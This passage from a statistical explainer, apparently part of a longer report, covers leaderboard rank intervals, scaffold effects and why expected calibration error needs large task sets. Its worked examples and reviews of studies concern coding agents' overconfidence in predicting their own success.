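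| GPT-5.6 | 45.7 | 8 | 3–10 |
| Kimi K3 | 45.4 | 9 | 3–10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.2 | 10 | 10 |

Fable 5 came third, but it could rank anywhere from third to ninth, because only the two Opus models above it are significantly better and only Opus 4.8 is significantly worse. Among the seven models in the middle, only 2 of 21 pairs differ significantly even without correcting for multiple comparisons, which is about as many as chance alone would produce. This analysis assumes the 280 chains are independent, although they come from 140 repositories.

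The interval for Opus 5.5 contains only first place, even though its lead over Opus 5 was not significant after correcting for all 45 pairs. The method corrects each model's interval only for the nine comparisons that involve that model. Neuhof and Benjamini guarantee 95% coverage for a model that the reader chose in advance. They warn that this guarantee does not extend to a model chosen because of its rank, as when a reader looks up the winner and then reads its interval. Other methods produce intervals that hold for every model at once, but these are usually wider.

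A popular shortcut is to resample the tasks many times, rank the agents each time, and report the middle 95% of each agent's ranks as a bootstrap interval. In simulations by Neuhof and Benjamini where some models were exactly equal, these intervals contained the true rank 66% of the time, compared with 98% for their own method. The shortcut is therefore least reliable at the top of a leaderboard, where readers most want to use it, because the models there are often nearly equal.

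Rank intervals also don't show the size of the gap between models' scores. Third and ninth place may be six points apart, as in the table, or half a point, so a leaderboard should show the scores and their intervals next to the ranks. Neuhof and Benjamini have another method, which predicts a model's rank on a new dataset. It requires at least three datasets, so it does not apply to a leaderboard based on a single coding benchmark.

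### Scaffolds compared with ranks

As of July 2026, the Terminal-Bench team had run six of the models on its 2.1 leaderboard with two scaffolds each. Changing the scaffold moved a model's score by 0.4 to 8.1 points, with a median of about 4. The median gap between adjacent ranks was about 1 point.

The differences on SWE-bench Verified are larger. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 168 and 317 tasks across nine scaffolds, a range of 29.8 points, while the entire top thirty spans 8.8 points. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of scaffolds, since a range over nine entries is naturally wider than a gap between two. Liu and colleagues also caution that teams chose their own scaffolds and put different amounts of work into them, so the data do not show how much of the difference the scaffolds themselves caused.

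On the Terminal-Bench leaderboard, which model comes first depends on the scaffold. With their developers' own scaffolds, GPT-5.5 leads Claude Fable 5 by 83.4% to 83.1%. With the benchmark team's scaffold, Fable 5 leads by 80.4% to 78.2%. With 89 tasks, neither lead is large enough to establish which model is better.

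## Why calibration error needs more data than a pass rate

Pass rates, the gaps between them and the resulting ranks depend only on which tasks agents solve. Calibration is how closely an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, so it depends on the stated confidence as well. If the match is good, a developer can accept a patch after a quick look when the agent's stated confidence is 95%, and review it line by line when it is 60%.

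A pass rate is one average over all n tasks. Calibration error depends on a separate success rate at each level of confidence, so each of those rates is based on only a few of the n tasks.

### Ten predictions worked by hand

When expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps between confidence and success rate, it weights each bin's gap by the bin's share of the tasks. With n_b for the number of tasks in bin b,

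ECE = sum over bins of (n_b/n) × |success rate in b − mean confidence in b|.

Suppose an agent states its confidence on ten tasks and the evaluator uses two bins.

| Bin | Confidence on solved tasks | Confidence on failed tasks | Mean confidence | Success rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.30 | 1/4 = 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Above 0.5 | 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.7, 0.9 | 0.80 | 4/6 = 0.67 | 0.13 |

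The ECE is 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.133 = 0.10.

A reliability diagram plots the same information, with one point per bin. Mean confidence is on the horizontal axis and success rate is on the vertical axis. A calibrated agent's points lie on the diagonal. Here the points are at (0.30, 0.25) and (0.80, 0.67), both below the diagonal, so the agent looks overconfident. The ECE is the points' average vertical distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of tasks in each bin.

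With only these ten predictions, the ECE is sensitive to a single outcome and to the choice of bins. If the agent had solved the task it failed after predicting a 0.9 probability of success, the ECE would have been 0.04. If the evaluator had put each stated probability in its own bin, the ECE would have been 0.30.

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, doesn't use bins. It is the average of (confidence − result)², where the result is 1 for a solved task and 0 for a failed one, so a lower score is better. The ten squares add up to 2.30, which gives a score of 0.23.

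### Chance gaps add up

Good and bad luck on individual tasks tends to cancel out in a pass rate, so the pass rate is right on average for any number of tasks. In the expected calibration error (ECE), luck cancels out only within each bin, not between bins, which biases the ECE upwards.

The size of this bias is easy to derive for a perfectly calibrated agent whose tasks fill B bins equally. Each bin holds n/B tasks. In a bin where the stated confidence is close to p, the success rate averages p and has a standard error of

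s = √(p(1 − p)/(n/B)) = √(B × p(1 − p)/n).

The gap therefore follows roughly a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation s. The average absolute value of such a quantity is s × √(2/π), or about 0.8s. Averaging over the bins gives

average ECE ≈ √(2B/(πn)) × mean of √(p(1 − p)).

This agent's true calibration error is zero. The table gives the average ECE we would measure with ten bins, next to the standard error of a pass rate.

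| Tasks | Standard error of a 50% pass rate | Average ECE, confidences near 0.5 | Average ECE, confidences spread evenly from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.071 | 0.178 | 0.140 |
| 100 | 0.050 | 0.126 | 0.099 |
| 164 | 0.039 | 0.099 | 0.077 |
| 500 | 0.022 | 0.056 | 0.044 |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.040 | 0.031 |
| 2,294 | 0.010 | 0.026 | 0.021 |

For a calibrated agent with confidences near 0.5, the expected calibration error (ECE) measured with B bins averages √(2B/π) times the standard error of the pass rate, or about 2.5 times with ten bins. Reducing the average ECE to the size of that standard error takes 2B/π times as many tasks, or about 6.4 times with ten bins. For example, the pass rate has a standard error of 0.05 with 100 tasks, but reaching an average ECE of 0.05 takes about 640.

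Repeating the measurement on another 100 tasks would not expose the problem, because this agent's ECE would vary by only about 0.03 from set to set, less than its pass rate would. Several evaluators would get values near 0.13 and conclude that they had confirmed one another's results. About one in 20 evaluators would get 0.18 or more.

The bias shrinks as the true error grows. When an agent is far too confident in a bin, chance widens the gap about as often as it narrows it, and rarely changes its sign. The next table applies the same bell-curve approximation to agents whose confidence is off by a fixed amount in each of ten bins, with success rates near 0.5.

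| True gap in every bin | Average ECE, 100 tasks | Average ECE, 500 tasks | Average ECE, 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.126 | 0.056 | 0.040 |
| 0.05 | 0.132 | 0.070 | 0.058 |
| 0.10 | 0.151 | 0.105 | 0.101 |
| 0.20 | 0.216 | 0.200 | 0.200 |

With 100 tasks, the measured expected calibration error (ECE) of a perfectly calibrated agent and that of an agent whose confidence is off by ten percentage points everywhere differ by only 0.025 on average. This is less than the spread of a single measurement, so ECE on a small set is enough to detect a badly calibrated agent but not to reliably distinguish a good one from a mediocre one.

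In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022) simulated results for a perfectly calibrated model whose confidences resembled those of a real image classifier. With 200 images and the usual 15 equal-width bins, the ECE was systematically large. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, give an exact result for the version of ECE that squares the gaps. If a calibrated model's confidences are spread evenly, this squared ECE averages almost exactly B/(6n), where B is the number of bins and n is the number of tasks. With ten bins and 100 tasks, that is 0.017, and its square root is 0.13.

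### Too few bins hide real errors

The bias grows with the number of bins, but using very few bins can make the measured calibration error too low. Suppose an agent states 60% confidence on half of its tasks and solves 40% of them, and states 80% on the other half and solves them all. Its confidence is off by 20 points on each half. A single bin covering both halves has a mean confidence of 70% and a success rate of 70%, so the measured error is zero.

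Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, prove that, with unlimited data, binning can understate the calibration error but never overstate it. For any choice of bins, some pattern of results gives a binned error of zero when the true error is at least 0.49. In their test on 25,000 images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, 15 bins gave an error of about 0.02 for a recalibrated classifier, but finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice that.

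A measured ECE therefore has two errors that push in opposite directions, so it is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the true value. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, bound both errors and look for the number of bins, B, that minimises their sum. The error from wide bins shrinks like 1/B, while the error from having only n samples grows like √(B/n). The sum is smallest when B grows in proportion to the cube root of n.

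| Tasks | Cube root of n, rounded | Tasks per bin | Average ECE of a calibrated agent, confidences near 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 20 | 0.089 |
| 500 | 8 | about 62 | 0.050 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 0.040 |
| 8,000 | 20 | 400 | 0.020 |

With 100 tasks, the rule gives about five bins. A calibrated agent would still show an ECE of about 0.09, and the success rate in each bin would have a standard error of up to 11 points. Under this rule, halving the error takes eight times as many tasks, compared with four times for a pass rate.

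The rule describes how the number of bins should grow with the number of tasks, so using exactly the cube root is only a convention. It also assumes a limit on how fast the success rate changes with confidence. If that limit is 1, as it is for a calibrated agent, the bound for 100 tasks and equal-width bins is lowest at about ten bins. The bound is 0.57 there, which is far too loose to tell whether five or ten bins would be better.

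Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable if an agent can state any confidence between 0 and 1. Few tasks will share exactly the same value, so the success rate at 0.73 has to be estimated from tasks at nearby values. Chatterjee and Barber restate a known result that, for any estimator and any sample size, some patterns of results make the estimate of the squared error wrong by about 0.125 on average. An agent that states only a few round values, such as 70%, 80% and 90%, avoids this difficulty because each value can have its own bin, but there will still be chance gaps between the stated confidence and the observed success rate.

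Kipnis (2026), in *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing*, works out the same trade-off for forecasts of continuous quantities. His formula gives the largest number of bins at which a test can still detect a given error. In one example with 5,000 forecasts, the limit is 303 bins. The limit grows with the square of the number of forecasts, so with 100 forecasts it would be less than one bin. The formula does not apply directly to pass-or-fail tasks, but it illustrates how quickly the number of usable bins falls as the set gets smaller.

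### Equal-count bins and the debiased estimator

The simplest improvement is to choose the bin boundaries so that each bin holds the same number of tasks. Models often state high confidence on most tasks, so equal-width bins put nearly all of them in the top bin and leave too few in the other bins to measure calibration there. Roelofs and colleagues simulated results from fits to ten image classifiers and found that equal-count bins consistently gave less biased estimates of calibration error than equal-width bins.

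In *Estimating Expected Calibration Errors*, Posocco and Bonnefoy (2021) found that equal-count bins did worse than the standard method when used without other changes. Roelofs and colleagues measured the average error over many sets, whereas Posocco and Bonnefoy measured a near-worst-case error for a single set, which also includes the estimate's variability. Someone with one small benchmark is closer to the second situation.

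A more direct remedy is to subtract the part of the gap that chance would produce. Meteorologists published the method in 2012, and Kumar and colleagues later analysed how much data it needs. It uses squared gaps, because the contribution of chance to a squared gap has a simple form. In a bin with n_b tasks and success rate y, the estimator replaces

gap² with gap² − y(1 − y)/(n_b − 1)

and then takes the weighted average as before.

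For the ten predictions above, the average squared gap is 0.012. The correction is 0.25 × 0.75/3 = 0.063 in the lower bin and 0.67 × 0.33/5 = 0.044 in the upper one, with a weighted average of 0.052. Subtracting this from 0.012 gives a debiased estimate of −0.04. A squared error can't be negative, so this result only means that the gaps are smaller than chance alone would typically produce. The ten tasks gave no evidence of overconfidence, although the ECE of 0.10 seemed to show some.

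Kumar and colleagues prove that, apart from a logarithmic factor, the ordinary estimator needs a number of samples proportional to B/E² to estimate the squared calibration error E² to within half its value, where B is the number of bins. The debiased estimator needs a number proportional to √B/E², roughly a threefold saving with ten bins and a tenfold saving with 100. With either estimator, detecting an error half as large takes four times the data. The proof assumes that no bin is much emptier than the others, and it leaves the constants unspecified, so it does not give an actual number of tasks.

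The debiased estimate is still noisy. For a calibrated agent with confidences near 0.5, its standard deviation is about √(2B) × p(1 − p)/n, or 0.011 with ten bins and 100 tasks. About one estimate in 20 would exceed 0.02 by chance, and the square root of 0.02 is 0.14. An agent therefore has to be off by around 14 points for 100 tasks to have an even chance of showing that it is miscalibrated. The correction also doesn't reveal errors hidden inside wide bins. For the ordinary ECE, which uses absolute gaps, Kumar and colleagues offer a similar correction that worked well in their experiments but has no proof behind it.

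### Letting the data choose the bins, or using none

Roelofs and colleagues proposed the monotonic sweep, which removes the need to choose the number of bins by hand. It starts with two equal-count bins and adds more until a higher-confidence bin has a lower success rate than the one before it, then uses the previous number of bins. The method assumes that a sensible model's success rate should not fall as its confidence rises, so a reversal is probably noise.

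In simulations based on real classifiers, the sweep's average bias was about 31% smaller than the debiased estimator's, but the debiased estimator was better for perfectly calibrated models. The choice between them therefore depends on how well calibrated the evaluator expects the agent to be, which is what the evaluation is meant to find out. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) still uses the sweep for all its calibration figures.

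On a small set, the sweep may stop very early. With 100 tasks in five bins, the success rates of neighbouring bins can easily fall out of order by chance. If the sweep ends with only two bins, the result shows little more than whether the agent is overconfident on average.

More recent estimators avoid bins. Chatterjee and Barber's rankECE sorts the tasks by confidence and subtracts each task's confidence from its result. It then multiplies each difference by the next one in the list and averages the products. Luck on neighbouring tasks is independent, so the products average zero for a calibrated agent. If the agent is overconfident in some range, the differences there are negative on average, so the products of neighbouring differences are positive on average. The estimate is on average no higher than the true squared calibration error, and only slightly lower if the error varies smoothly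 with confidence.

Chatterjee and Barber compared rankECE with four rules for choosing the number of bins, using simulated data and product reviews with samples of 100 to 10,000. On average, rankECE came closer to the true calibration error. The rule that uses n/20 bins stayed biased upward as the sample grew, because it always puts 20 items in each bin. Using ten bins worked for two of the four review classifiers but gave inconsistent results for the other two.

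These are averages over 100 repetitions, and a single estimate can be far off. By their formula, the RankECE estimate for a calibrated agent with confidences near 0.5 has a standard deviation of 0.25/√n, where n is the number of tasks. RankECE therefore needs 500 tasks to reach the standard deviation of 0.011 that the debiased estimator with ten bins has with 100 tasks. RankECE in effect uses bins of two tasks each, which hide very little miscalibration but are very noisy.

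*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) defines calibration error differently, as the improvement that the best possible correction of the stated confidences would bring. Its method learns a correction on some of the data and measures the improvement on the rest. Because the learned correction is never better than the best one, the estimate is on average at or below the true error. The method also works for the ordinary ECE with absolute gaps, and it can split the error into overconfidence and underconfidence. It was among the most accurate of 17 estimators in the paper's tests on pass-or-fail predictions. With few tasks, however, it has little data to learn from, and a poor correction can put the estimate far below the true error. The paper also proves that no unbiased estimator of calibration error exists, even in the simplest setting.

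### Intervals for the squared error

A calibration estimate needs a confidence interval as much as a pass rate does, but the usual method, the bootstrap, fails when the calibration error is small. Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error*, found that bootstrap intervals then contained the true value much too rarely, because the estimator behaves differently near zero. For a miscalibrated model, the estimates follow a bell curve around the true value and their error shrinks like 1/√n, while for a calibrated model the error shrinks faster and the estimates follow a different curve.

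The method starts from a debiased estimate of the squared error, allows for both cases, and includes zero in the interval when the estimate is small enough. In simulations with only 100 data points, repeated 1,000 times per setting, its 90% intervals contained the true value close to 90% of the time. Two other general-purpose methods were also valid but gave wider intervals.

The method used to compute a confidence interval can reverse a conclusion about calibration. For a model that predicts Alzheimer's disease, the estimated calibration error was 4.5%. The bootstrap interval ran from 3.0% to 11.3%, which suggests that the model is miscalibrated. The interval from Sun and colleagues ran from 0 to 8.3%, so the data were consistent with perfect calibration, but also with an error of 8%. That upper end matters to a developer who wants to rely on the model's stated confidences. The guarantee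 for Sun and colleagues' interval holds for large samples and assumes that the error varies smoothly with confidence.

### What the Brier score can replace

The Brier score is an ordinary average over tasks, so it doesn't have the ECE's upward bias. Standard errors and paired comparisons work as they do for partial-credit scores. For a calibrated agent with evenly spread confidences, the score averages 0.167, with a standard error of about 0.02 on 100 tasks.

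A drawback of the Brier score is that it mixes calibration with how well the agent's confidence separates tasks it will solve from tasks it will fail. The score equals the squared calibration error plus the average of q(1 − q), where q is the true success rate at each stated confidence. The second term is small when the separation is good.

Suppose two agents each solve 70% of tasks. Agent A states 70% confidence on every task. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for choosing which patches to check, and its Brier score is 0.21. Agent B states 90% on half of the tasks and solves all of them, and states 50% on the other half and solves 40%. Its confidence is off by ten points on each half, but its Brier score is lower, at 0.13. B's confidence is more useful for most practical purposes, and the Brier score reflects that. But the score would mislead a reader who wants to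 know whether an agent solves 90% of the tasks on which it states 90% confidence.

The Brier score doesn't make small calibration errors easy to detect either. Confidence that is off by ten percentage points on every task raises the score by only 0.01, which is half a standard error on 100 tasks. The Brier score is still a better headline figure than ECE for a small benchmark, because it measures a broader quantity without bias.

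### Experiments that vary the number of items

Posocco and Bonnefoy trained 540 classifiers on synthetic data and measured each one's ECE on about two million held-out items. They then applied several ECE estimators to sets of 30 to 500 items. All the estimators had very large errors on the smallest sets, and they advise against using any of them on so little data. Above about 300 items, many of the estimators performed alike, so the choice of estimator matters less at those sizes, but this does not mean that the estimates were accurate.

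For confidence in the predicted class, the best estimator at almost every sample size used a smooth curve instead of bins. But Roelofs and colleagues found that another smoothing estimator had by far the largest bias on confidences like those of real image classifiers. How well an estimator works therefore depends on the confidences it is applied to, and good results on synthetic data may not carry over to a coding agent.

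In *The Confidence Trap*, Sabir, Kängsepp and Sharma (2026) measured the effect of sample size for the language model DeepSeek-8B on WinoBias, a test of gender bias in pronoun use. They drew 100 subsets of each size from the test's 771 sentences. The last column of the table gives the spread corrected for a flaw in this design.

| Sentences | Mean ECE | Spread (standard deviation) | Corrected spread |
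|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.263 | 0.038 | 0.039 |
| 100 | 0.252 | 0.026 | 0.027 |
| 150 | 0.243 | 0.018 | 0.020 |
| 250 | 0.242 | 0.015 | 0.019 |
| 500 | 0.240 | 0.008 | 0.013 |

The subsets were drawn without replacement from the same 771 sentences, so the large ones overlap heavily. Two subsets of 500 share about 324 sentences on average, so they differ less than independent samples would. Dividing the spread by √((771 − n)/770), the standard correction for an average, roughly estimates the spread between independent samples. At 500 sentences, the correction raises the spread from 0.008 to 0.013. The corrected spread falls by about half from 100 sentences to 500, as the square-root rule predicts, whereas the published spread falls by 70%.

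The mean ECE falls by only 0.023 from the smallest subsets to the largest. This model is badly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.24 on the full set, and small samples inflate ECE least when a model is badly calibrated. A well-calibrated model would have shown a much larger drop.

Roelofs and colleagues also asked how many items are needed to detect miscalibration with a 5% false-alarm rate. Their sweep method missed fewer cases than the standard ECE, especially below 10,000 items. Detecting an error of two percentage points still took more than 10,000 items, and with fewer than 500, only errors above ten points could be detected reliably.

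## Judging calibration results from about a hundred coding tasks

A study with 100 tasks can answer some questions about an agent's calibration but provide little evidence on others. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) measured how well coding agents predict their own success on 100 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench Pro. Their results range from a gap of 55 percentage points to differences of two or three, so they are a good test of what conclusions 100 tasks can support.

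### Confidence before, during and after the work

Three models attempted the tasks. For each attempt, a second agent built on the same model estimated the probability of success. Before the work, it saw only the issue and the repository and could not run code. During the work, it saw the attempt so far at 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. After the work, it saw the finished patch. In an additional "adversarial" version, it was told to look for bugs in the patch before giving an estimate.

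| Model | Tasks solved | Mean confidence before | Mean confidence after | Mean confidence after looking for bugs | Gap after the work (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% | 39 ± 10 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% | 55 ± 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% | 34 ± 10 |

The gap is mean confidence minus the pass rate, from unrounded figures.

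### The overconfidence

Gemini 3 Pro estimated that it had solved 77% of the tasks, but it had solved 22%. The standard error of the 22% pass rate is 4.1 percentage points, so the 55-point gap is about 13 standard errors.

This calculation leaves out the variation in the estimates, but we can include it using the published figures. The gap is the average of confidence minus result across tasks, and the variance of that difference is the Brier score minus the squared gap. Gemini's Brier score was 0.65, which gives a variance of 0.65 − 0.55² = 0.35, a standard deviation of 0.59 and a standard error of 0.059 for 100 tasks. The 95% interval for the gap runs from 43 to 67 points. With the same spread, even 20 tasks would have given an interval of 29 to 81 points, so 100 were more than enough to show that this model is badly overconfident. The other two models' gaps are about seven or eight standard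 errors from zero.

Every estimate made before or after the work also had a worse Brier score than a constant forecast at the model's own pass rate. Gemini scored 0.65, while forecasting its 22% pass rate for every task would have scored 0.17. Claude came closest when it looked for bugs, scoring 0.26 compared with 0.20 for the constant forecast.

Kaddour and colleagues also describe the overconfidence as asymmetric. On failed tasks, 62% of the estimates were 70% or higher, while on solved tasks only 11% were below 30%. But an agent that estimated 80% every time would show an even more extreme asymmetry, so this mostly repeats the finding that the agents are overconfident.

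The drop in Claude's confidence as it worked is also large enough to trust. Its average confidence fell from 58% a quarter of the way through a task to 17% at three quarters, and it fell on 97% of tasks. The 17% was below Claude's actual success rate of 27%.

### How well confidence separates successes from failures

A developer who wants to know which patches to check needs confidence to be higher on successes than on failures. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen solved task has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failed one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

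GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates had an AUROC of 0.62 before the work and 0.58 after it. Kaddour and colleagues found that AUROC also fell for Claude (from 0.64 to 0.55) and Gemini (from 0.53 to 0.51). They suggest that a plausible patch raises the reviewer's confidence and draws its attention away from how hard the task is. In one of their examples, an agent estimated a 45% chance of success before the work because it would have to find an exact setting name without a reference. After seeing the patch, the agent raised its estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

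The explanation may be right, but 100 tasks are too few to establish the pattern. The 95% intervals for GPT are 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and 0.46 to 0.70 after it. For Claude they are 0.49 to 0.78 and 0.42 to 0.67. All four include or touch 0.5, so the data barely show that the estimates separate successes from failures. GPT's intervals are wide because it solved only 35 tasks. Its 35 successes and 65 failures make 2,275 pairs, but a different set of 35 successes could change many of those pairs at once.

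Kaddour and colleagues acknowledge that none of the differences is significant and call their consistency across three models suggestive. This is weak support, because three independent comparisons would all point the same way a quarter of the time by chance, and these models attempted the same 100 tasks, so their results are not fully independent. Detecting a true difference of 0.04 with 80% power would take roughly 1,900 tasks if the errors in the two AUROCs had a correlation of 0.5, and about 3,800 if they were uncorrelated, far more than the 731 tasks in the public set of SWE-bench Pro.

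The changes in AUROC during the work are just as uncertain. Gemini's rose from 0.49 to 0.64 and Claude's fell from 0.62 to 0.52, but Kaddour and colleagues give no interval for either change. Gemini solved only 22 tasks, so its AUROC has a standard error of about 0.07 at each point. Claude's fall in confidence correlated weakly with the result (p = 0.04), but the study tested three models, and Holm's correction would require a p-value below 0.017. Claude's confidence also fell further on the tasks it went on to solve, so treating the drop as a warning of failure would have been misleading.

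### The fall in ECE from 0.42 to 0.30

Telling the reviewer to look for bugs lowered GPT's ECE from 0.42 to 0.30. The upward bias of ECE matters little here because both errors are large. Most of each error is average overconfidence, which was 0.39 with the standard instructions and 0.26 with the adversarial ones.

Both reviewers judged the same patches, so the two figures are not independent. If GPT happened to solve unusually few of these 100 tasks, that raised both errors by about the same amount. Subtracting one average gap from the other cancels the results and leaves only the change in stated confidence on each task. Treating the figures as independent therefore gives the wrong answer. Each has a standard error of about 0.05, so the difference would have a standard error of 0.07, and a fall of 0.12 would not be significant (p ≈ 0.09).

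Kaddour and colleagues do not give the spread of those changes, but their other figures imply that GPT's confidence had a standard deviation of roughly 0.2 under each set of instructions. The average change would then have a standard error of about 0.03 if the two sets of estimates were unrelated, and about 0.04 in the worst case, where they moved in opposite directions. The fall is at least three standard errors in both cases, so it is very probably real.

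A paired bootstrap would test the ECE itself. Each resample must keep a task's result together with both confidences. The interval should cover the difference between the two ECEs, calculated with the same binning rule. Sun and colleagues' warning about bootstrap intervals concerns errors near zero, so it does not rule out this use.

ECE can really fall without the reviewer getting better at spotting bad patches. GPT lowered its confidence by 0.11 on solved tasks and 0.12 on failed ones. Subtracting 0.12 from every estimate would have had almost the same effect, without raising the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52. Gemini and Claude lowered their confidence more on failed tasks than on solved ones, as a useful review should (0.18 versus 0.05 for Gemini, 0.16 versus 0.08 for Claude), but neither difference is significant (p = 0.18 and p = 0.09).

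### An ECE of 0.01 after rescaling

Kaddour and colleagues also rescaled GPT's standard estimates by Platt scaling, which replaces each confidence c with

1/(1 + e^−(wc + b)),

where w and b are the values that best fit a set of observed results. The ECE fell to 0.01. The paper does not state whether the fit and the score used the same tasks.

If they did, a calibration error near zero was almost guaranteed. Ordinary fitting makes the average new confidence equal the pass rate, here 35%. GPT's original confidence hardly separated successes from failures, so the best w is small and the new values all lie close to 35%. They therefore fall into one or two bins, where the fitting makes average confidence and success rate agree.

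Cross-validation, which repeatedly fits on some of the tasks and scores on the rest, would not fix this. Suppose we divide the 100 tasks into five groups of 20 and predict the pass rate of the other 80 tasks for every task in a group. The five rates differ slightly but average exactly 35%, so the ECE is again zero if they all fall in one bin.

We should expect an ECE above 0.01 on another 100 tasks. If we used the pass rate on the first 100 as a constant forecast for the new ones, the ECE would average about 0.05. Even a constant forecast equal to the true pass rate would average 0.04, because the observed rate varies by chance. An ECE of 0.01 is therefore lower than perfect calibration usually produces on 100 tasks. This does not prove that the forecast was fitted and scored on some of the same tasks, since a constant forecast at the true rate would do this well about a quarter of the time.

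Spiess, Gros and colleagues (2024), in *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code*, call this problem "bucket collapse". They check for it with the skill score,

1 − Brier score/(p(1 − p)),

where p is the pass rate and p(1 − p) is the Brier score of a constant forecast at that rate. A skill score of zero means that the confidences are no more useful than the pass rate alone. After rescaling, they leave out the ECE wherever the skill score is below 0.05. For GPT-5.2-Codex the constant forecast scores 0.23, so a Brier score for the rescaled estimates would show whether they had any value beyond that.

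### Where the concern about small sets comes from

The phrase "unstable results" comes from *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (April 2026), where Lin, Liu and colleagues apply it to software-engineering sets of 120 to 164 tasks. They cite Spiess and colleagues for the concern.

That earlier study tested GPT-3.5, Codex and CodeGen2 on five datasets. The two small ones were 120 single-line bugs from Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs, and HumanEval's 164 problems. The others had 880, 1,988 and 3,000 items. The models' confidence was generally a poor guide to whether their code was correct. For example, only 52% of the lines that GPT-3.5 completed with an average token probability above 90% passed the tests. Platt scaling with five-fold cross-validation lowered the average ECE from 0.32 to 0.03, though the average includes cases of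 bucket collapse. Rescaling did not improve the skill score for program repair.

Spiess and colleagues warn that results on the two small sets may not generalize, and they recommend larger ones because of the noise they observed. They did not test the effect of test-set size, and comparing their datasets cannot isolate it because the datasets also differ in task, language and grading. They did vary the amount of data used to fit the rescaling, and found that it could take more than 64 examples to beat a constant forecast, with gains continuing into the hundreds. This is useful to anyone planning to rescale, but it does not show how test-set size affects the stability of the score.

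Lin and colleagues also assume this effect. They say a reliable calibration score requires test sets as large as theirs (777 bugs, 900 code-review comments and 1,041 security flaws), but they never rescore smaller subsets to check. The arithmetic supports their choice. With ten equally filled bins and confidences spread evenly from 0 to 1, a perfectly calibrated model would have an average ECE of 0.09 on 120 tasks and 0.03 to 0.04 on sets the size of theirs.

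Lin and colleagues fitted the rescaling on separate training sets of 1,615 to 1,917 examples, which avoids the doubt about the ECE of 0.01. Across 14 open models, the best measure of confidence was the lowest probability the model gave to any token in its revision. On the 777 bugs, its ECE after rescaling was 0.04 to 0.08. Even perfect calibration would produce an ECE of about 0.04 on this many bugs, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 between methods mean little, and the paper gives no intervals for them.

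A larger set does not prevent forecasts from collapsing into a few bins either, so they also count how many of the ten bins contain any forecasts. For the model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a confidence score averaged over the whole revision had an ECE of 0.02 but filled only two bins, and its Brier score of 0.21 was hardly better than the 0.22 of a constant forecast. The lowest-token score was more useful, with eight bins filled and a Brier score of 0.18, but ECE alone would rank it lower because its ECE was 0.05.

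Their second method fits a separate rescaling to each cluster of similar tasks. Of up to 60 combinations of settings, they report the one with the best calibration scores. On the 777 bugs, the method lowered ECE by 0.01 to 0.07, and some of that gain may come from picking a combination that scored well by chance. The largest reductions, of up to 0.16 on code-review comments, are harder to explain that way.

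### How other coding studies report uncertainty

Two further studies from 2026 did calculate intervals. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) used 305 of the harder tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Its method has a language model break the claim "the agent succeeded" into smaller claims, estimate each one from the record of the attempt, and multiply the estimates. The method's ECE was 0.09, compared with 0.17 to 0.24 for five versions of asking a model directly.

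They compared the methods with the paired bootstrap that the GPT result needs, keeping the three agents' attempts at each task together when resampling. All five improvements in ECE, of 0.08 to 0.15, had intervals that excluded zero. The same analysis showed that the new method separated successes from failures less well than two of the other methods, by 0.08 and 0.09 in AUROC. Claude's difference of 0.09 in the 100-task study was about as large but remained unresolved. They state that they did not correct the intervals for the number of comparisons.

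One of their comparisons again shows that near-constant forecasts can have a low ECE without distinguishing passes from failures. A method based on token probabilities had an ECE of 0.10, almost as low as the best. Its confidences averaged 69%, close to the 73% pass rate, and had a standard deviation of only 7 points. Its AUROC was 0.47, slightly below the 0.5 expected from chance.

In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) ran four models five times each on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The study compared how often an agent submitted a patch with how often the patch passed the tests, and did not ask agents to state their confidence. GPT-5 submitted a patch in every run and solved 44%, a gap far too large to be due to chance, even with only 50 tasks.

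Mehta's intervals for the share of tasks solved are too narrow to support claims about similar tasks. The interval for Claude 4.5 Sonnet is 60% to 70%, which probably reflects only run-to-run noise. Claude averaged 65% and solved 27 tasks in all five runs, and those two facts alone imply a half-width of at least 10 points once the interval also accounts for the choice of tasks. Gemini's lead over GPT-5 (50% versus 44%) is therefore unproven. In a separate experiment, Mehta gave the agents bugs that someone had already fixed, and every model edited the correct code in most of its 50 runs. Those runs covered only ten tasks, so the rates are imprecise.

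| Study | Tasks scored | Intervals reported |
|---|---|---|
| Mehta | 50, five runs each | Submission and pass rates |
| Kaddour and colleagues | 100 | AUROC, but not ECE or Brier score |
| Spiess and colleagues | 120 to 3,000 | Amount of data for rescaling only |
| King and colleagues | 305 | Paired differences in ECE, Brier score and AUROC |
| Lin and colleagues | 777 to 1,041 | None for ECE or Brier score |

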